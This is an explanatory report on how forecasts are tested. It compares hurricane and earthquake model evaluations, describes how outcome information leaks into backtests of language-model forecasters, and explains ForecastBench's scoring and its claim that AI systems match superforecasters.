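| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

Average intensity error in 2025, in knots:

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HAFS | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: HAFS |
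|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's Atlantic track forecasts had errors 15% to 18% lower than the official forecasts at lead times of 24 to 72 hours, an advantage that Cangialosi and colleagues describe as slight. The gap looks smaller in skill scores (78% against 74% at 48 hours) because both forecasts were far better than the baseline. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

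In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) also claimed, based on the storms of 2023 and 2024, that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The real-time results from 2025 broadly support this. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day track error of 66.5 nautical miles was close to ECMWF's two-day error of 65.2. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's three-day track error was clearly lower than ECMWF's two-day error. DeepMind's three-day intensity errors were close to HAFS's two-day errors in both regions.

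The five-day claim did less well. DeepMind advertised a lead of 140 km over ECMWF's ensemble, but in the NHC's tables its lead over ECMWF's model was about 90 km in the eastern Pacific and under 3 km in the Atlantic. This isn't a strict test, because the tables omit the ensemble and contain only 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic and 49 for the eastern Pacific.

The official forecast was not independent of DeepMind's model, because the forecasters could see its predictions and borrow from them. The evaluators weren't entirely independent of the model either, since John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez co-authored DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. But the NHC's scoring rules are much older than the model, which leaves little room for favouritism.

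### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts grew in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Florida television station, reported that up to 6 September DeepMind had the most accurate tracks of any publicly available model, and that its five-day track forecasts were about 30% better than the official ones. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in mid-October.

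James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of DeepMind's paper, compiled these preliminary figures. The center didn't publish its own report on 2025 until the end of March 2026.

They also combine the Atlantic with the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane all season (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). Most of the forecasts therefore probably came from the Pacific, where DeepMind already had a large five-day advantage in 2025. The 30% doesn't show that the model's five-day forecasts have improved in the Atlantic.

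The model changed between the seasons, from producing 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, so the two seasons test Google DeepMind's forecasting operation rather than one fixed model. But DeepMind released the code and weights in August 2026, so an outside group could now run an unchanged version through a whole season.

A lower average error doesn't necessarily make a forecast more useful. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors but jumped around from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Officials who have to order evacuations need a stable forecast, and the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one.

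DeepMind's record does not carry over to other AI models either. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its physics model did but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in backtests on 2025 storms. A buyer should wait for live results before relying on that figure.

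### The AI Weather Quest

Weather forecasting becomes much harder beyond two weeks because the current state of the atmosphere is less and less useful for prediction. Since August 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a real-time contest for forecasts in this range. Every week, teams forecast near-surface temperature, sea-level pressure and precipitation around the world for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32.

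For each point on the map, a team gives a probability for each of five categories. For temperature, for example, these range from the coldest fifth of past weeks to the warmest, using weeks from the same time of year over 20 years. A forecast based on climatology, meaning the historical frequencies alone, would give each category 20%.

ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the scoring. Let Y be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in a given category or a lower one, and let O be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up (Y − O)² over the categories, and the ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the result with climatology:

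RPSS = 1 − (RPS of the forecast ÷ RPS of climatology).

A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a negative score means that the team would have done better to submit climatology.

Suppose a team gives the five categories probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to warmest, and the week turns out to be in the warmest fifth. The team's RPS is 0.1² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.7² = 0.765, and climatology's is 1.2, so the RPSS is 0.36. If the week had been in the coldest fifth, the RPSS would have been −0.47. The RPS penalizes near misses less than distant ones, but it is proper, whereas the rule FluSight once used to credit near misses was not.

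For the rankings over each 13-week period, ECMWF adds up the scores for all places and weeks, then divides the sum by climatology's total. Teams must submit every week under the same model, so they can't skip difficult weeks. The leaderboard also shows unranked physics-based forecasts as a second reference.

Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that only five models beat climatology at both horizons from September to November 2025, and only seven did from December to February. Across the two periods, 39 models submitted enough forecasts to qualify.

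The same model, MicroDuet, led at both horizons in both periods. This makes luck a less likely explanation, even though the contest ranks each team by the best of up to three models. MicroDuet, from a team that includes Microsoft, Harvard and MIT, uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it significantly outperformed them on all three variables. The best model that used no physics-based forecasts, one of ECMWF's own entries, showed clear gains only for precipitation.

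AI models have done better at shorter range. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI system had 5% to 15% lower errors than its physics model on most variables, up to 15 days ahead. A developer who cites such results to sell a four-week forecast is relying on evidence from a much easier task.

ECMWF organises the contest, enters it and produces the dataset used as the true values for scoring, which creates a potential conflict of interest. But it publishes the evaluation code, and its own model didn't win. ECMWF reports that by the summer of 2026, more than 45 teams had taken part and the number of models beating climatology had grown. The contest's second year adds forecasts of tropical storm days and of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical rainfall that affects weather around the world.

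### Earthquake forecasts that the modellers cannot touch

Seismologists cannot predict the date of a particular earthquake, so they forecast rates, such as the expected number of earthquakes of a given size in each small area over five years. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that grew out of work in southern California, tests these forecasts. For long-term forecasts, modellers submit a fixed table of rates. Next-day forecasts depend on the latest earthquakes, so modellers submit their code and a testing centre runs it on each day's data. Modellers who want to change their code must enter the new version as a separate model.

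CSEP freezes the code, so its results, unlike an epidemic hub's, apply to one particular program. Freezing the code also means that a bug a person could fix in an afternoon can spoil years of forecasts.

Before the start of 2006, a California experiment that CSEP took over collected five-year forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. Thirty-one such earthquakes had occurred by the end of 2010. The best forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, who assumed that larger earthquakes would strike where small ones had been frequent.

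David Rhoades and colleagues then tried to improve on this forecast by combining it with others from the experiment. They measured the improvement by the information gain per earthquake:

gain = average of ln(a/b) − (A − B)/N.

Here a and b are the rates that the new and old forecasts gave for the place and size of each earthquake that happened, A and B are the total numbers they forecast, and N is the number observed. The second term stops a model from gaining by raising its rates everywhere. In 2014, Rhoades and colleagues reported gains of about 0.25 for the best two-model combinations covering all of California. If the two forecast totals are equal, a gain of 0.25 means that the combination's rates were typically 28% higher where earthquakes happened. Rhoades and colleagues had fitted the combinations to the same five years of earthquakes they used to measure the gains, and they warned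 that the gains needed prospective confirmation.

In a 2022 paper in *Geophysical Journal International*, José Bayona and colleagues tested 16 of the combinations on earthquakes from 2011 to 2020 and found that none was significantly more informative than the forecast by Helmstetter and colleagues. Rhoades and colleagues published the combinations after part of that decade had passed, but this could only have helped the combinations, so it can't explain this result.

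The ten years contained only 40 target earthquakes, and many belonged to two clusters, a swarm near Hawthorne, Nevada, in 2016 and the Ridgecrest sequence in California in 2019. A forecast that happened to give Ridgecrest a high rate would get credit for each target earthquake there. The number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so 40 earthquakes above 4.95 imply about four above 5.95 and fewer than one above 6.95. The decade had one above 6.95, at Ridgecrest. A test that consists mostly of magnitude 5 earthquakes is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecast would do on the magnitude 7 earthquakes that people fear most.

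Seismologists can test forecasts against more large earthquakes if they test worldwide, since well over a hundred of magnitude 6 or more occur in a typical year. But a model that works well worldwide may still be poor in California.

### Why some gains survived and others did not

The hurricane and earthquake results differ partly because of the number of independent outcomes available. DeepMind trained its model on nearly 5,000 past storms, while Rhoades and colleagues had 31 earthquakes for fitting and choosing their combinations. With so few earthquakes, a combination can easily look good because it fits where those particular ones happened.

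A prospective test with few outcomes is also less likely to detect a real gain, so Bayona and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against a large, reliable improvement than against a small one.

The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence in every field. The NHC's 135 Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours came from at most 11 storms, and if a model's forecast for a storm is wrong at noon, its forecast at six will probably be wrong too. The AI Weather Quest scores thousands of map points each week, but its first two periods covered only 26 weeks, and one large weather system can affect many points at once. DeepMind's advantage in forecasting storm tracks is convincing because it appeared in two ocean regions and has continued into a second season.

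A large number of outcomes protects against luck but not against leakage, as the COVID-19 backtest of Google's ERA system showed.

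## Backtests of language-model forecasters and how the answers leak in

Developers of language-model forecasters can run a system on thousands of questions about past events and score it immediately. A prospective test takes much longer. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater scored their system on 1,610 questions about prediction markets that had already closed. When they tried open markets, they had 64 results after eleven days.

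In Google's epidemic backtest, the leak came from revised hospital data. A language model is harder to isolate from later information because it has learned from a large part of the internet, often searches the web, and answers questions that someone chose after the events had happened.

### Outcomes in the training data

If a model's training text reports how an event turned out, asking the model to "forecast" the event partly tests its memory. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, devised a test for foreknowledge that doesn't require access to the training data. They treat every outcome as the sum of a part that was predictable at the time and an unpredictable remainder. A forecast made without foreknowledge cannot correlate with the remainder. They therefore look for outcomes that were almost entirely unpredictable and check whether the model gets them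 right.

They gave Meta's Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. The calls took place between September and November 2019. They asked the model for the company's risks in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction reduced the leak by less than half.

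In a second experiment, the model read the biographies of both candidates in US House elections and named the likelier winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%. Unlike the COVID-19 result, this one is evidence of leakage only if such close races are assumed to be unpredictable. If incumbents have an edge even in close races, for example, some of the accuracy could come from forecasting skill.

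A model that fails the test has foreknowledge, but one that passes may still have foreknowledge that the test didn't detect.

Removing names and dates from the prompt, or telling the model to ignore its knowledge, doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 competition questions and found that models told to ignore their knowledge did not perform as they did when they actually lacked it. Asking for structured reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. The two conditions used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

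### Uncertain cut-off dates

The obvious solution is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. Developers usually publish a cut-off date, but they intend it as guidance for users, and it may not cover text added in later stages of training.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official training cut-off of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't regard this as proof that the model had been trained on data from after October, because newspapers that month had already discussed a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the date.

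The release date is a firmer limit than the stated cut-off, since a model's fixed weights can't contain anything later, though hidden instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few months between the stated cut-off and the test questions. But the time between cut-off and release has been shrinking, which leaves fewer questions, mostly about the near future. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, explains in *Backtesting with LLMs* that testing on events from a year ago or more would require an older and much weaker model. A backtest of a current model therefore can't show how well it forecasts five years ahead.

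### Search results from after the forecast date

Most serious forecasting systems search the web, because a model's own knowledge is out of date. In a backtest, developers often set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited this method on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

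They ran 10 to 20 searches per question and collected about 100 pages, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did this with Google and then with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. GPT-OSS-120b graded each page for leakage, from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (reveals the answer).

| Worst leak among the pages for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
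|---|---|---|
| At least later information on the topic (grade 1) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (grade 2) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least major leakage (grade 3) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (grade 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the cut-off. The share was over 46% for questions from 2021 and about 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. Two people also graded 134 of the pages. The model's grade matched theirs in 76% of cases, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

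The audit traced the leaks to several causes. One page about North Korean missile tests dated from 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article was itself harmless, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the dates on the pages would not have caught the leak. An omission can also reveal the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war and the question was whether there would be one by 2024.

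El Lahib and colleagues then measured how the leaks affect a forecaster's score. They had GPT-OSS-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer.

| Documents given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only leak-free pages | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leakage or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
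| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The abstract summarises this as a score of 0.10 with leaky documents and 0.24 without. The model did hardly better with clean pages than if it had always answered 50%, but it looked like an excellent forecaster with fewer than five leaky pages.

This difference is larger than the inflation to expect in a typical backtest, because every question in the experiment had an answer available and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones. If 2.6 out of 100 pages gave the answer, a system that read ten of the 100 at random would find the answer about a quarter of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because a forecasting system looks for the most relevant pages. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

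A search engine can leak information about later events even if every page it returns is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may well have existed in 2018, but today's engine ranks them by what people have cared about since the pandemic.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

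Including a question in a backtest can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which someone could have asked in 2021. A developer who runs a backtest in 2025 needs old questions with known answers, and this one qualifies because the Queen died in 2022. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been open, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

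The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset did not meet this condition, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason.

Hindsight bias is stronger when developers generate questions from later news. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and in more detail than anyone would have thought to ask about. For example, one question in the Daily Oracle dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero before the event, but one who knew that the question came from a newspaper would say "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too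 specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions without any news. On Daily Oracle's four-option questions, it got up to 80% right, against 25% for guessing. It could hardly have predicted the events, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59% right, against 50% for guessing. Developers can run this check with little compute on any question set before they use it.

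### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which was GPT-4o with a prompt and a news search. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus events. It was right 87.7% of the time and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one event. The researchers called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds usually beat individuals.

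Critics soon questioned the search filter and the cut-off date. On the forum LessWrong, where the announcement was posted as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter tried one of the developers' examples, an Israeli attack on Iran before May 2024. With Google's date limit set to 1 October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The commenter partly withdrew the criticism after finding that the bot's code checked when articles had last changed, but doubted that the check was reliable.

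Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of language-model forecasting, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, compared with 0.141 for the crowd. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the House in late October 2023, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

The developers defended both their screening of articles and the word "superhuman". The re-test doesn't settle what went wrong. Halawi's questions seem to have been harder, since the crowd scored 0.141 on them and 0.095 on the original set. They could have been harder still for a bot with poor access to news. But the bot still lost clearly, even though the re-test used its own search method and any leak through search would have helped it there too.

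The original result was also weaker than it looked, because the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that its developers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, notes that the adjustment lowered the bot's Brier score from 0.100 to 0.093. The crowd's score was 0.095. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* argued that a fair comparison would treat both sides the same way. FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest, because a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its own work obsolete.

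### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues were more careful. In their system, ten copies of a language model search for news and forecast independently. A supervising copy looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches, and replaces the average forecast only if it reports high confidence in the change. A final formula moves the probability p away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge:

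adjusted forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3.

The formula turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. The value a = √3 comes from earlier theoretical work, so the developers did not tune it on the test questions. They also applied the formula to the human forecasts, and their system still did better, even with the value of a that worked best for the human forecasts.

The main backtest used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.111. The difference is not statistically significant.

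The base model was OpenAI's o3. The report gives its cut-off as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates precede the July 2024 forecast date, but the later one does so by less than two months, and OpenAI did not publish o3's system card until April 2025.

#### Measuring the leaks

The system's search tools also leaked later information. A search about a company's shares as of July 2024 returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. To estimate how often this happened, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results, then checked 502 results by hand.

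| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 16 | 9 |
| No leak | 65 | 412 |

The detector flagged 236 of 4,411 results. In the sample, 20% of flagged results were real leaks, which implies about 47 among the 236. The detector caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample, or 64%, which implies it missed about 26 in the full set. The estimated total is therefore about 73 leaks, or 1.65% of all results.

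This is probably an underestimate. The detector flagged 16% of the hand-checked results but only 5% of all results, so the sample seems to overrepresent flagged results, which makes the detector's catch rate look too high. Among the sample's 421 unflagged results, 2.1% were leaks. If that share held for all 4,175 unflagged results, the detector would have missed about 89 leaks instead of 26, and the overall rate would be about 3%.

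A low rate per search result can still affect many questions, because the system runs many searches for each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) audited a different system and found at least one flagged result for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

Alur and colleagues therefore checked how much the leaks affected the score. Without the supervisor and the final adjustment, the system scored 0.1159. The score was 0.1161 when they removed everything the detector had flagged, and 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. The results are reassuring, but a single page can reveal an answer, and neither check covers leaks that the detector missed.

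In the search audit, leaky pages improved the Brier score by about 0.13 on the affected questions. If leaks helped the system by the same amount, 13 leaked questions out of 498 would account for its whole lead over the superforecasters, and about 50 would mean its true score was 0.01 worse than theirs. The claim that it beat the superforecasters is therefore fragile, but the claim that it came close to them on these questions is fairly robust.

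Another test by Alur and colleagues shows how badly leakage can distort a ranking. On the questions from closed prediction markets, GPT-OSS-120b appeared to beat every other base model and even the market price. They called this result a mirage after finding leaks in 17% of the model's news queries, affecting 57% of the questions.

#### The live check

Leakage was impossible on the 64 live markets, where the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance. If the questions were otherwise similar, the uncertainty would be about 2.8 times as large as with 498 questions. All 64 markets closed within days of the forecasts. The comparison was with market prices, so it does not test whether the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters.

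On the 1,610 questions from closed markets, the system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted combination of the two scored 0.106, which suggests that the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price lacked, provided that this information didn't come from leaks.

### Archives, older models and leak detectors

FutureSearch avoids live search by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while the question is still open. In later tests, its forecasting agents can search only this archive. *FutureSim* (2026) uses a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles, cuts off web access, and releases articles to the agents as the simulated date advances. Such archives keep out later edits if the copies date from before the outcome, but search rankings can still leak the answer if the search method uses later knowledge. Agents also can't find anything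 the collectors didn't save, so the test may not capture how well they search the open web.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects to frozen archives for that last reason. Its own system allows live searches and filters the results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that the filter is given the question and its known answer, so what the agent reads can depend on the outcome even if no page reveals it. For example, if a merger went through and the filter hides every page that hints at this, the agent may be left with reports of obstacles, whereas a failed merger would leave it with optimistic reports. *Yesterday's Tomorrows* proposes a filter that isn't given the answer.

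Filtering also leaves some leaks behind. *OracleProto* (2026) used an automated auditor to check 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, and found leaks in 137 (1.37%). People then checked 1,000 of the results the auditor had called clean and found no leaks. The true share among all the results called clean could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper bound), which would add about 30 leaks.

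To avoid foreknowledge in the model itself, Sarkar and Vafa recommend using models whose training text ends before the test period and was selected without hindsight. A collection of old articles about companies that still exist today, for example, would teach a model that companies rarely fail. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of such models, each trained on text up to a given year, and compares them on predicting share prices from news headlines. When a version with later training text replaced the properly dated ones, the return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which gives an idea of how much foreknowledge can add. But a test of a small, specially trained model can't show how accurate a vendor's much larger model is.

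Some detectors test an existing model for foreknowledge. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistic called lookahead propensity, based on the probabilities a model assigns to successive words. Other detectors search a model's written reasoning for facts from after the forecast date. This is difficult because a sentence about next month's election may report a result or only mention the schedule. A detector can prove that a backtest leaked, but it can also miss leaks.

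### Logical-consistency checks

Some errors can be found without knowing any outcomes. A user asked FiveThirtyNine for the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and *AI forecasting bots incoming* records the answers as 35%, 30% and 30%. These can't all be right, because a weapon before 2030 is also a weapon before 2040.

If the bot traded at its own probabilities, this contradiction would lose it at least 5 cents in every case. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the event happens. A trader could sell the bot the 2030 contract for 35 cents and buy the 2040 contract from it for 30 cents, which leaves the trader 5 cents ahead. If Iran got a weapon before 2030, the two $1 payments would cancel out. If it got one in the 2030s, only the bot would have to pay, and if it got none by 2040, neither side would.

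Consistency checks work on questions about the distant future, and developers can run thousands at once without waiting for outcomes. They are good at finding unreliable systems. But consistent answers, such as 1%, 2% and 3%, could still be far too low. The checks also don't detect leakage, since a system that had memorised every outcome would also give consistent answers.

### When a backtest is still useful

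Leakage usually makes a system look better than it is, so a poor backtest result is more trustworthy than a good one. One such poor result is the AIA Forecaster's loss to the market on 1,610 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes another. The Financial Times backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, controlling for the training cut-off, and the system only matched the market. Good Judgment has an interest in this result because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

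Developers also need backtests to find bugs and choose between designs. If two versions use the same model and archive, leaks will often help both about equally. The comparison becomes unreliable if one version searches more or reads more pages, because it has more chances to find the answer. Comparing different base models is riskier still, as the GPT-OSS-120b result showed.

Sarkar and Vafa suggest that researchers at least report results separately for the periods before and after a model's cut-off. A sharp drop in performance after the cut-off would be a warning of leakage, although the later period might have been harder to predict. Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods with different starting dates, since a single event such as a presidential election can affect many questions at once. A system that happened to predict the right winner would look skilful on all of them.

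Some systems developed with strict backtests have later done well in live tests. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* names the AIA Forecaster and Foresight-32B, a smaller model that reached first place on a live sports leaderboard. But these are selected successes, and developers who don't backtest have also stayed competitive in Metaculus tournaments. It is still unclear how well a good backtest predicts a good live result.

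## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench tests language-model forecasters only on questions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since 2024. In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as a group of superforecasters. This is a fair reading of its data, although the superforecasters made their forecasts two years earlier and answered different questions. On the half of the test that comes from prediction markets, most systems did worse than if they had copied the market price the organisers recorded for each question.

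### How a round works

Every two weeks, software draws 500 new yes-or-no questions for ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes them as half market questions and half dataset questions. Market questions come from the betting and forecasting sites Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One in September 2025 was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of political violence. One of these was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years ahead.

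The software picks the questions ten days before the deadline and records each market's price that day. Teams receive the questions at midnight UTC on the day of the deadline and have until the end of that day to submit, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, explain that the long list of questions and the short window make it impractical for people to answer by hand. Forecasts are due before the outcomes occur, so the answers can't leak into them as they can in backtests.

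A system can't gain by skipping hard questions, because the organisers fill in missing answers. In the original design, a missing dataset answer became 50%, and a missing market answer became the market's price on the deadline day. A team could therefore have left every market question blank and scored exactly as well as the market. The rule has since become stricter. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026, missing answers counted as 50% and a system had to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

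There are three leaderboards, which news reports have sometimes confused.

| Leaderboard | Questions scored | What entrants may use | When a system appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | dataset only | any tools | once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about 10 days |
| Tournament | dataset and market | any tools, plus the recorded market price | after 50 days |
| Baseline | dataset and market | no tools and no market price | after 50 days |

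The institute introduced the 50-day wait because earlier rankings were unreliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports, for example, that four Google DeepMind entries on the preliminary board ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had dropped below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

The human forecasts all come from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the median is the "superforecaster" entry on the leaderboard. In the first results, this entry had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best language model.

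### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Today's systems answer none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. A plain Brier score would favour whichever group had the easier questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty.

For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score, based on the price on the deadline day, from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gave an event a 90% chance, a forecaster gave it 80%, and it didn't happen. The market's score is 0.81 and the forecaster's is 0.64, so the adjusted score is −0.17. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

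Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general level of error, the question's difficulty and random noise, and estimates all the levels and difficulties together. Forecasters who answered none of the same questions can then be compared through others who share some questions with each of them. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older language model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that same model by 0.04 in 2026. The estimate would put the new system 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters.

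This works only if the older model is as good, relative to the questions, in 2026 as it was in 2024. But its knowledge becomes more outdated every month, so it would be easier to beat in 2026, and the new system would look better than it is. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cut-off. The comparison then has to pass through several models in turn, and each step adds some error.

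The market questions don't need such a chain, but the comparison assumes that the market is equally hard to beat in every round. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, today's systems have a harder benchmark to beat than the superforecasters did.

The adjustment is still much better than none. According to Dominus, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking in the institute's simulations, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

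Finally, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the whole question pool to each adjusted score, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score, and converts it to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100.

A score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. An index of 70 doesn't mean the forecaster was right 70% of the time.

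Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this after readers objected. For a single question, the index falls in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance would get the best expected score by reporting 100%. With ten independent questions, the best report is very close to the forecaster's actual belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score because Brier scores are averaged before they are converted to the index.

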